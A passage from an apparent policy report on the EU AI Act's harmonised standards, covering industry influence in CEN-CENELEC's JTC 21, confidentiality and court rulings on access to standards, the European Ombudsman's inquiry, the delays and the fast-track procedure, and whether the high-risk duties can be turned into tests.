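Time is the larger burden. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that consolidating her side's feedback while participating actively in meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents, and then faced people with twenty years' experience who knew the procedures by heart.

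The workload grew as the drafts advanced. In June 2025, Working Group 2 put the risk management and quality management standards to an internal ballot, which drew more than 1,300 comments on the first and more than 1,100 on the second. The experts had to work through them in a long series of meetings, and by December they were still reviewing over 400 requests to reconsider decisions on the risk management text. JTC 21 had already issued a health and safety paper that March, advising experts on how to handle the stress of heavy workloads.

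More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 in late 2024 were highly or very highly similar to texts from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Annex III organisations have no automatic place in those bodies. Dornier said that, even if they did, following the work at both levels would require them to double their resources. Corporate experts often sit on committees at both levels and can settle a point internationally before it reaches JTC 21.

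Experts who bring prepared text also have an advantage. Shrishak explained that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company can offer its own internal policy, which frames the discussion and makes the final standard cheaper for that company to follow. A rights group rarely has an equivalent document ready.

The committee has often been short of contributions. In September 2025 Working Group 4 was still expecting text, including from civil society, on human oversight, transparency and logging. Three months later Working Group 3 needed more contributions on datasets, where academics have much to offer. An outsider with enough time could therefore still shape important passages. This became harder in October 2025, because the small drafting groups for the six delayed drafts were open only to "already active experts". ETUC reported in November that some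 working group members had objected.

The effect of the experts from outside industry is harder to establish. Several told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June 2025 to agree joint comments on the two drafts then under ballot, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Neither account identifies a clause that the committee rewrote as a result. In 2026 ETUC described influencing the content of a standard as "challenging" and the system as "pay to play".

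The definition of risk is the clearest case of a changed text. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies balance harm to people's rights against "opportunity and profit". The expert said nobody had challenged it at the international level until JTC 21 examined it against the AI Act. JTC 21's wider membership may well have helped, but the Commission also opposed the international definition, and the expert did not say who objected first.

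### Technical knowledge and private interests

The Commission defends a central role for industry by arguing that turning legal duties into technical specifications requires people who know how AI systems work, and many of them work for companies. It also argues that companies will be the main users of the standards, so they have good reason to make sure the requirements are practical. At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission officials attributed much of the delay in the standards to a shortage of technical expertise. If they were right, the committee would find it very hard to work without company engineers.

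Corporate Europe Observatory proposed applying the Commission's rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rejected the proposal, arguing that such a rule would exclude every provider of AI systems from JTC 21. This is a good objection to copying the whole rule, but a weaker one to limiting how many seats one company or sector may fill, since the providers' engineers could still take part.

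Critics reply that much of what the committee decides is not technical. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has pointed out that the Act's requirements are often ambiguous. Article 9, for example, requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without specifying how much risk that is. An engineer can measure how often a CV filter wrongly rejects women and how often it wrongly rejects men. Whether a gap between the two rates is acceptable is a moral question, and the company that sells the filter has a financial interest in the answer. Giorgi asked whether private parties should make such decisions at all.

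*Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma that some commentators see for the standards bodies. They arguably lack the legitimacy to settle value questions themselves, but if they wait for consensus among people with opposed interests, they may never get it, because even researchers have not settled how best to detect and reduce bias. Giving civil society more seats would not fully resolve this dilemma. It would make the bodies' own decisions on these questions easier to defend, but it could make consensus slower to reach.

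The proposed remedies address different problems. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, focuses on access. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* calls for adequate funding and simpler ways for small firms, unions and civil society to take part. It also wants some subjects kept out of standards, including workers' rights and collective bargaining. ETUC also wants wider participation, and agrees that standards should not cover matters that employers and unions should negotiate between themselves.

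Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, argued in the university's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that the Commission should use the delay to issue common specifications after an open public process. This would move more of the decisions, including the value choices, to an institution that answers to the European Parliament. The Commission would still need technical advice, much of it from the same companies, but it could hear that advice without letting them help decide.

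In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and did not require a change in the committee's composition. She noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

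## What can the public see of the standards while they are being written?

Outsiders can find out which AI standards are in preparation, and they can read and comment on each full draft for about three months during the Enquiry stage. They cannot read earlier drafts or meeting minutes, and no public list shows who is writing the text or who employs them. The Court of Justice has ruled that the public has a right to see harmonised standards once they form part of EU law, but it has not ruled on the documents that lead up to them. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025.

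### The confidentiality rules

CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations state that working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. JTC 21's minutes and list of participants also stay inside the committee. In January 2025 the European Commission gave data protection and copyright as the reasons.

The copyright argument reflects how the standards bodies earn money. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the exploitation rights in their contributions, for the benefit of the national bodies, which sell the finished standards. Experts may keep using their own text as long as this does not harm sales or other exploitation of the joint work.

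Each participant must also follow a code of conduct, and every meeting starts with a reminder of it. Participants who repeat something from a meeting may not reveal the identity or affiliation of other participants without their consent, unless the information is in the official minutes. Under this rule, an expert could tell an outsider that another participant had argued for a weaker test, but not which company that participant worked for. In its January 2025 response, the Commission cited this code as evidence that transparency is a principle of standardisation.

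Even insiders cannot easily look up who employs each expert. JTC 21 keeps its documents on an online platform that requires a personal login. According to the European Commission, the platform's member list shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. A participant told Corporate Europe Observatory about seven experts who had the same line manager. Such a list would show them only as appointees of seven different countries.

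### What outsiders can read

| Material | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Work programme | Anyone |
| Inclusiveness newsletter | Anyone |
| Working drafts, agendas and minutes | Participants, and a few Commission officials with a login |
| Names of experts and the national bodies that appointed them | The same people |
| Experts' employers and clients | Nobody, from the platform's list |
| Draft at Enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body |
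| Finished standard | Anyone who buys it; after citation, also anyone who requests access from the Commission |

EU law requires the standards bodies to publish their work programmes online. JTC 21 also has a website and a LinkedIn group. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more to inform the public about AI than they usually do for other standards.

The Inclusiveness newsletter is the most informative of these sources. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that about 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the November 2025 plenary, and that Japan and Canada had sent observers. But the newsletter can describe the work only in general terms. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025) told readers that all ongoing projects were confidential and referred them to their national standards body for details.

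The general public can read a whole draft only at the enquiry stage. CEN and CENELEC describe enquiry as open to all interested parties "via the members", so readers go to their national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. The cost depends on the body. DIN and the British body, BSI, normally let anyone who registers read and comment on drafts on their websites for free, and sell copies to those who want to keep one.

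The public can read a draft standard, but only late in the process. The first public draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, came a year after the project's approval. JTC 21 revised the text after Enquiry, and the public did not see the result until CEN and CENELEC published the standard. A reader can compare the two versions, but cannot learn from them who proposed a change or which alternatives the committee rejected. By contrast, the AI Office published successive drafts of the code for general-purpose models.

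### James Elliott: a private text as EU law

Fee-based standards used to count as self-regulation beyond the reach of the courts, according to the legal commentary *When the technical meets the political*. This changed with the Court of Justice's judgment in *James Elliott Construction* of 27 October 2016. An Irish builder had used crushed stone under a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell. The builder sued the supplier. Part of the dispute concerned a harmonised standard for such material, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a document that a private body had written.

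The Court held that it could interpret the standard. A private organisation had drafted it, but at the Commission's request and to implement the essential requirements of an EU directive. The Commission also monitored the work, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission had published its reference in the Official Journal. The Court concluded that a standard with these effects forms part of EU law. The ruling did not make the standard compulsory, and it left the Irish courts to decide whether the supplier had broken its contract.

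The Court's argument that the standards bodies' text should count as law depends heavily on the Commission's control over those bodies through what the judgment calls "detailed monitoring". The Commission therefore cannot easily disclaim responsibility for how the bodies work on the grounds that they are private.

### Public.Resource.Org: a right to read the law

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. They relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right to access documents that EU institutions have written or received. Under Article 4(2), an institution must refuse access if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The Commission refused on this ground. The General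 Court, the lower of the two EU courts, upheld the refusal in July 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned it on 5 March 2024.

Following *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice held that the standards were part of EU law because they had legal effects. Companies are formally free to ignore a standard, but following it may in practice be the only way to show that a product complies. The Court then relied on the rule of law, a founding value of the EU under Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union. People must be able to find out what the law requires, including a parent checking whether a toy is safe as well as the company that makes it. The Court found that this interest in knowing the law outweighed the commercial interests of the standards bodies.

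Kanevskaia's case note, *Is it really all about the money?*, summarises the result as a rule that harmonised standards "should be freely accessible". The judgment's direct effect is narrower. The Commission has to give access to people who ask for it, but the Court did not order it to put every standard online. The Court also left open whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard at all, and receiving a copy under the access regulation does not give a person the right to republish it. Fortuna (2024) reported for Euronews that the ruling could still curb the standards bodies' lucrative business.

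The judgment first mattered for AI in October 2026. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, and that a standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. By that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since 14 October, when its citation took effect.

### Drafts, minutes and names

Neither judgment settles whether the public may see the working documents for a standard. The European Commission argues that it may not. In its view, drafts, experts' contributions, agendas and minutes give no presumption of conformity and have no legal effect, so they are not part of EU law. It concludes that there "cannot be" an overriding public interest in any of these documents under *Public.Resource.Org*, and that it must refuse access because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

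The argument is right that a draft the committee may still change is not law, and that the Court's main reason for disclosure does not apply to it. But its conclusion goes too far. The Court found that a document's status as law was enough to create an overriding public interest, but it did not rule out other grounds. A person might have good reason to know who is writing a text that will soon help determine whether a hiring system counts as fair, even though it has no legal force yet.

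The commercial argument is also much stronger for some documents than for others. Free copies of a late draft could reduce sales, because the draft may be close enough to the finished standard that some buyers would use it instead. A list of experts' employers seems unlikely to affect sales. The argument has some force for minutes, which can reproduce proposed text, but the committee could remove those passages before publishing the minutes.

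The Commission also told Corporate Europe Observatory that it did not have the documents the group had requested. On 12 May 2025 the group had asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The Commission's digital department replied on 28 August that it did not receive agendas and minutes "directly" and had no documents showing affiliations. It later told the Ombudsman that it had held no documents about JTC 21's membership or ongoing work at the time of the request.

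This is difficult to reconcile with the rest of the Commission's account. Its officials had reviewed all the draft standards only three months before the request. Five officials in one AI Office unit can open JTC 21's folders on the platform, and CEN's 2025 report on the standardisation regulation describes the Commission's access to CEN's draft standards as permanent. The Commission may mean that its staff only read the documents on someone else's platform and never kept copies. If the access regulation does not cover documents read this way, a standards body can keep its papers from the public by letting officials log in instead of sending them files.

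Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to reconsider its answer, but did not. It had to ask before going to court, so no judge has examined the Commission's position.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The group took its case to the Ombudsman instead, on 16 July 2025, while its access request was still pending. The Ombudsman has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, so the complaint was about the Commission, which in the group's view had let them work in secret. It asked for four changes:

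- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards.
- It should ensure that consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- The minutes and working documents of the committees and working groups should be public.
- The Commission should do more to balance the interests represented.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the AI standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also pointed to the Commission's January response, in which it denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it", and found this hard to reconcile with recent case law. She put 13 questions to the Commission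 and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It now acknowledged that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting of a standard and accepted that it had to monitor the work in detail, but it still insisted that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies. As evidence of its oversight, it listed several improvements it had made since *James Elliott*, including a handbook on standardisation. The edition it cited, however, dates from 2015, the year before the judgment. It also noted that CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have enabled small firms and civil society to take part.

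This reply did not satisfy the European Ombudsman on transparency. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she thanked the Commission for its detailed answers but wrote that important issues remained. She rejected the idea that the Court had already decided the matter, because the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal instruments to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about their work.

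The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use "the means at its disposal" to get these bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and she added a series of suggestions, which the summary does not list. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

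The Ombudsman found that the Commission broke no rule of good administration by leaving the confidentiality rules in place, and she cannot force it to change them. But she did not accept that confidentiality was purely an internal matter for private organisations.

The Commission could most obviously act on her advice through the standardisation request, which already contains the duty to report on participation. If the Commission replaces the current request when it expires in February 2027, it could ask CEN and CENELEC to publish experts' affiliations as well, though they would be free to refuse the request. Amending the law would be a more lasting solution. The consumer organisation BEUC had already argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the standardisation regulation should reflect the special status of harmonised standards as part of EU law.

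### Disclosure without exclusion

Corporate Europe Observatory bases its proposed reform on the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. In an earlier inquiry into these groups, the European Ombudsman recorded the Commission's view that all relevant documents of active groups, including agendas and minutes, should be in a public register. The Commission objects mainly to the declaration that members have no conflict of interest, which it says would shut AI providers out of JTC 21.

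This objection does not account for how companies take part in expert groups. The Commission's 2016 rules require the declaration from people appointed in a personal capacity, who are supposed to be independent. A company or trade association can instead join as an organisation, in which case it speaks openly for its own interests and must join the EU's public register of lobbyists. But JTC 21's working group experts also serve "in a personal capacity", even when an AI company pays their salaries. Copying the rules word for word would therefore exclude them, as the Commission fears. Treating them as representatives of their employers for disclosure purposes would avoid this.

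Three of the complaint's four demands could be met by publishing information, without excluding company experts. A Microsoft engineer can still explain how to test a model when a public list names their employer. Some national standards bodies already publish the membership of their mirror committees, and this has not stopped companies from taking part.

The Commission's response to disclosure on its own is much weaker. It wrote only that the effect on CEN-CENELEC's "business model would have to be assessed", which is a reason to investigate before publishing drafts but hardly a reason to withhold affiliations. Data protection is a more serious concern, because a list of named experts contains personal data. JTC 21 could ask experts for consent when they join, or publish the number from each employer without naming anyone. It would first have to collect this information, since the platform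 does not show it.

The code of conduct protects experts who want to speak freely, perhaps against their own employer's position, and publishing minutes that show who said what might make them more cautious. But minutes can record the decision, the main arguments and any sustained objection without attributing them to individuals. The committee could also publish them after each Enquiry, when the public has already seen a draft and can understand the arguments.

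Consultants would be the hardest group for a disclosure rule to cover. A list of employers would name the consultancy but not the client, whose identity matters most. Some consultants have promised their clients confidentiality and might leave rather than name them, so the committee could lose some expertise. A narrower rule would require consultants to name only clients who pay for their work in JTC 21. This would miss a consultant who attends at their own expense and advises AI companies on other matters, but it would reveal when a company is paying for a second representative on the committee.

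## Why were the standards late, and what did the fast track change?

CEN and CENELEC missed both of the Commission's deadlines for the AI Act standards. The Commission had allowed less than two years for work that usually takes at least three, and few existing standards fitted the Act. In October 2025 the two bodies tried to catch up by giving six drafts to small groups of experts and by letting drafts skip the final vote. The quality management standard is the only requested one they are known to have finished by late 2026, and it appears to have used neither shortcut.

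### The deadlines

The first request, made in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025. The EU published the Act's final text in July 2024, so the experts had it for only about nine of those 23 months.

In April 2025 CEN-CENELEC said that work on the standards would "extend into 2026", past the scheduled date of August 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, Euronews). Two months later the Commission adopted its second request and set the deadline at 31 August 2025, although the standards bodies had already said publicly that they would miss it.

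In a presentation to member states that September, the JTC 21 secretariat gave the new deadline as August 2026, which does not match the request (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The date may be a mistake or an informal target, since the high-risk duties were then due to start that month.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC promised the key standards for the last quarter of 2026. They adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, in July 2026, more than ten months after the second deadline but ahead of the new target. Several others will probably miss that target. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gives April 2027 as their expected date, two months after the Commission's request expires.

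### Why the work took so long

The secretariat told national officials that the standards were late because they were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus among so many interests took time, and many of the experts were new to writing standards. Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. In 2025, the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith added the standards bodies' limited resources and a timetable that was tight from the start.

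The timetable is probably the main reason the standards were late. European standards take six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even at four years, standards requested in May 2023 would arrive in May 2027. Smith also pointed out that late standards are common in EU law. The revision of the European cement standard has been under way for over a decade, even though cement is not a new technology.

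Novelty made the AI standards harder to write, but it affected some drafts more than others. ISO and IEC were already writing an international standard on logging, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how the European text builds on it. The logging draft was among the first to reach Enquiry. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, also lists published international standards on data quality and unwanted bias, yet the European drafts on those subjects are among the slowest. An existing text saves time only if it fits the Act, and the Commission had already found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not.

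The secretariat's complaint about newcomers and the Commission's complaint about missing expertise are compatible, because only a few of JTC 21's experts draft text, and each additional reader can send comments that the drafters have to answer. The June 2025 ballots produced more than 2,400 comments. The secretariat asked national bodies to ensure that comments were of high quality and reflected a national consensus, which suggests that many did not. Training also came late. In December 2025, when the committee was more than four years old, ETUC reported that AFNOR, the French national body, was still developing training materials for current and prospective members.

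CEN and CENELEC do not employ these experts, so they cannot order them to work faster. A volunteer with a full-time job may need weeks to do what a paid drafter could do in days.

Disagreement about scope also caused delay. In its February 2025 review, the Commission criticised the scope and structure of the drafts. In November 2025 ETUC reported new scopes for the trustworthiness standard, prEN 18229 ("pr" marks a draft). Part 1 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 JTC 21 had changed the division again and given logging, transparency and human oversight a part each. In December 2025, two and a half years after the first request, the experts on risk management were still clarifying which organisations their standard applied to.

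The Commission's own checks caused some of the later delay. In November 2025 the cybersecurity group sent its draft to the Commission for a preview before Enquiry. The Commission found that the draft needed several improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. The draft entered Enquiry on 7 May 2026, but the iTeh Standards catalogue lists the due date for that step as 27 August 2025. At the November plenary the Commission confirmed that it would assess every requested standard before Enquiry. This takes time early on but should make the Commission less likely to refuse a finished standard.

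### The measures of autumn 2025

On 30 September 2025 the Technical Board stopped registering new JTC 21 projects that did not directly serve the Commission's request. It accepted that some proposals met a market need, but working groups now have to deal with the Enquiry comments on their requested standards before starting anything else.

At their joint meeting of 14 to 16 October, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC went further and asked JTC 21 to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each working group would receive a finished draft "for information and final comments" (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*) instead of working through the text with its editor. The update does not name the six drafts, but according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, they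 dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

The Boards also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the Enquiry vote was positive. The ordinary rules already permit this when the committee accepts no technical changes. Under the October decision, the committee would put off all the Enquiry comments until the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

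Suppose a consumer group notices at Enquiry that a test for bias misses one form of discrimination. Under the ordinary procedure, JTC 21 can correct the test before the final vote. Under the October decision, the standard would be published with the flaw if the Enquiry vote were positive. If the Commission cited the standard, companies could rely on the weak test until a revised version replaced it. A national body that considered the correction essential would have to vote against the whole draft.

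For EN 18286, twenty weeks passed between the end of the Enquiry and the close of the Formal Vote. A draft that skips both the revision and the vote could save most of that time.

### The protest

The leaders of several standards projects objected in a letter, which the regulatory news service MLex reported on 23 October in *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts went against CEN and CENELEC's internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, and asked the two bodies to restore the consensus process. The rule they had in mind is most likely the duty to seek consensus by reconciling conflicting arguments. CMS reported that drafters also expected the streamlined process to seriously harm standardisation.

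CEN and CENELEC answered the same day. They called the departure from the usual process "exceptional" and said it was meant to deliver the standards on time, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). In their own statement, they added that they had consulted the Annex III organisations, that the measure was temporary, and that every draft would still go to its working group and then to public Enquiry.

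A small drafting group does not in itself seem to break the rules, because one editor usually writes the draft anyway. The project leaders had a stronger case against the later steps. A working group that sees a text only for final comments has little chance to reconcile opposing views, and the committee could postpone dealing with comments made at Enquiry. CEN and CENELEC therefore defended each shortcut by citing a stage that the other shortcut had weakened. The national bodies still voted at Enquiry, so they could stop a bad draft.

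The project leaders were also defending their own position, since they stood to lose control of their drafts. But they knew better than the Boards how far those drafts were from agreement. They could also point to a recent success for the ordinary method, because Working Group 2 had agreed unanimously on the quality management draft on 14 October, the day the Boards' meeting began.

### What came of the fast track

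The chair of JTC 21 worked with the convenors and project leaders on a plan to carry out the decision. ETUC reported in November that the plan took the experts' concerns into account, but did not explain how. A month later ETUC described ordinary committee work on the same subjects, with internal ballots being launched on the two trustworthiness drafts and working drafts on datasets and bias still to come. It did not mention the drafting groups. Little else is public about what the drafting groups wrote or how the working groups received it.

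Drafting did not speed up dramatically after the Boards' October decision. In December JTC 21 expected both parts of the trustworthiness standard to enter Enquiry by mid-February 2026. Only the logging part is known to have entered Enquiry, and not until May. The drafts might have taken even longer without the decision, but the most disputed texts still did not reach the public on time.

Three requested standards entered Enquiry in May 2026: the cybersecurity draft, the risk management draft (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and the draft covering logging (CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). None of the Enquiry results appears to be public. For drafts that had not clearly reached Enquiry, the table gives their status in Luxembourg's July 2026 list.

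| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited since 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
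| prEN 18283 | Bias | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development in July 2026; the committee had planned Enquiry for February |

Accuracy and robustness are missing from the table. Part 2 of the trustworthiness standard dealt with them until at least December 2025, but Portail Qualité lists no general standard on them among JTC 21's main projects. Article 15 of the Act requires both, so JTC 21 will have to cover them somewhere.

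The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), took comments on the risk management draft from 10 May to 9 July, but DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a German comment period of 11 September to 11 November. An Enquiry that began in May would normally have closed by the end of August, even with the longest extension, so the German comments may have come too late for the vote unless CEN extended or repeated the Enquiry. JTC 21 could still consider them if it revises the text.

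### How the delay changed the law

On 19 November 2025, about five weeks after the Boards' decision, the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, under which the high-risk duties would apply only once the necessary standards and other support tools were available. Parliament and Council postponed the duties to fixed dates instead, starting with 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

Fixed dates are better than the Commission's proposal, under which slow drafting could have postponed the duties of companies whose own employees were helping to write the standards. There is no evidence that anyone stalled for this reason, but the law should not reward stalling.

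The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the changes as mostly cosmetic and wrote that Brussels had only bought itself more time. She mainly objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which a postponement does not change. For the standards, though, more time was a remedy, because the original schedule was so short.

Companies may still have too little time. If the remaining standards arrive in April 2027, and the Commission cites them about three months later as it did with EN 18286, providers of Annex III systems will have four or five months to apply them. *Making digital regulation work* presents a study in which the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute interviewed 23 leading AI providers in the EU. At that time, most standards were due by early 2026 and most high-risk duties in August 2026. The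 study found this schedule unrealistic for most organisations, especially small ones. The providers had an obvious interest in asking for more time, but the gap they complained about was longer than the one they may now get.

### Guidelines, common specifications and a twin track

CADE reports that the Commission is drafting guidelines in case the standards are not ready when the duties begin. The Commission had told the Ombudsman that any alternative must be available by then. A provider can learn from guidelines how the Commission interprets "sufficiently representative" data, for example, but following them gives no presumption of conformity. They also cannot help a provider that needs harmonised standards to avoid an outside assessment. Smith described the same problem under the Radio Equipment Directive, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments until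 the EU recognised the cybersecurity standards in 2025.

JTC 21 planned a technical report giving companies an overview of the coming standards and their terminology, partly to reduce the effect of late standards. The committee expected to send the report to Enquiry in early 2026, but it was still under development that July.

Unlike guidelines, common specifications would give companies a presumption of conformity, but in early 2026 the Commission had no plans for them. In October 2026 it proposed new rules for the whole standardisation system, which would clarify when it may use common specifications and set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests. The Brussels Times reported that the proposal would also let companies use interim results of standards work to support conformity. That could help with nearly finished drafts, but Parliament and Council would first have to adopt the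 rules.

Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw, who heads the firm Beyond Reach Consulting, want the EU to use common specifications for some subjects from the start. Under their "twin track" proposal, as the University of Birmingham explains, the standards bodies would keep standards meant mainly to make products work together or to ensure minimum health and safety. The Commission would oversee the drafting of common specifications where the interests of the people affected conflict directly with the provider's, or where protecting those people is politically controversial.

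Sorting the AI standards into these two tracks would be difficult. Bias clearly belongs with the Commission, and much of cybersecurity could stay with the standards bodies. But the risk management standard covers health, safety and fundamental rights in a single process, and splitting it could produce two sets of rules for the same system. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that the criteria need more work.

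The twin track would not necessarily be faster either, because the Commission would need the same scarce experts and open public consultation takes time. The better argument for the proposal is accountability. When JTC 21 fell behind, the Technical Boards shortened the stages at which experts and the public could object, and neither group had a direct way to hold the Boards to account. The Commission would at least have had to defend such a decision to the European Parliament.

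## Can the duties for high-risk systems be written as tests?

The duties for high-risk systems can only partly be written as tests. A standard can specify how to measure an AI system's errors, but someone still has to decide how many errors are too many. In the drafts that have reached the public, JTC 21 mostly leaves that decision to the provider, which has to justify and document it. This is reasonable for many technical properties but harder to defend when the error is discrimination, because the provider then sets the limit on a harm that other people suffer.

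### The Commission's checklist

Before the Commission cites a standard, it compares the text with a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission described its main criteria to the Ombudsman:

- The wording must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests must be reproducible, and they must show in an objectively verifiable way whether a product meets the legal requirements.
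- Requirements must concern the design and properties of the product, not the company or its competence and resources.
- The standard must be coherent with EU law, and it must neither interpret legal requirements nor repeat them unsuitably.

These criteria work well for a product like a soft toy. A standard can specify how hard a laboratory must pull at the toy's eyes, and the toy fails if an eye comes off. Two laboratories that follow the same instructions should get the same result. Neither has to judge how safe a toy ought to be, because the standard already sets the limit.

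With the AI Act, the rule against arbitrary choices conflicts with the rule against interpreting the law. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". If a standard only repeats that word, each provider has to make its own choice. But if the standard says, for example, that a CV filter may miss at most two percentage points more of the suitable women than of the suitable men, JTC 21 has decided what the law means. One way to avoid both problems is to specify how a provider must reach, justify and record its decision, as the public drafts on risk management and cybersecurity largely do.

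The European Commission's standardisation request is more permissive than the checklist. It allows specifications based on a process or methodology as well as on technology, and it calls for test procedures and objectively verifiable criteria only "where applicable". The Commission also concedes that a standard cannot always consider every purpose an AI system might have. In that case, the standard must at least cover a range of technical solutions, and the provider chooses among them with its own system in mind. The choice need not be arbitrary, but two careful providers could choose differently and both comply.

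### What the February 2025 review found

The Commission first applied the checklist to the AI standards in its February 2025 review of all the drafts. It found problems with the drafts' level of detail, fit and structure, but gave the Ombudsman no examples and did not explain whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed.

They were probably too vague. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a policy brief published about four months before the review, warned that standards containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. It added that too many requirements would also be counterproductive, especially if they were "overly abstract or open". The brief called for precise descriptions of the processes and methods that make a system trustworthy, so that others can verify the result. The Centre's staff then took part in the review,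 and vague standards are more likely than detailed ones to fail a checklist that forbids arbitrary choices.

The problem of fit arises because the Act's own duties depend on each other. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, described risk management as the backbone of the other requirements. Without it, a provider can't work out what level of human oversight is "effective" for its product, or what statistical properties are "appropriate" for its data. The provider therefore has to analyse the risks before it can finish applying a standard on data, and whoever decides which risks are acceptable also influences how good the data must be.

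The drafts refer to each other for the same reason. To apply the risk management draft of May 2026, a provider also needs the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which JTC 21 has since split into three parts. In its request, the Commission tells CEN and CENELEC to avoid long chains of such references. It also forbids standards from claiming to cover a legal requirement if they only refer to another standard that covers it. Otherwise a provider could follow references from document to document without reaching a requirement that anyone can check.

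### Testing a company instead of a product

Article 17 regulates how the provider manages its work, so any standard for it has to contain requirements for the company. This conflicts with the checklist's rule that requirements should concern the product. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the Enquiry draft of the quality management standard, has clauses on management responsibility, resources and staff competence. The Commission still cited the finished standard in October 2026, so it presumably does not apply the rule literally where the law itself regulates the company.

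The drafters linked the company back to the product through their definition of quality. In ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. In prEN 18286, it means that a system fulfils the legal requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Under this definition, a CV filter that employers love but that unlawfully screens out older applicants is of poor quality. The newsletter adamleonsmith noted that this surprises many people unfamiliar with quality management under product regulation.

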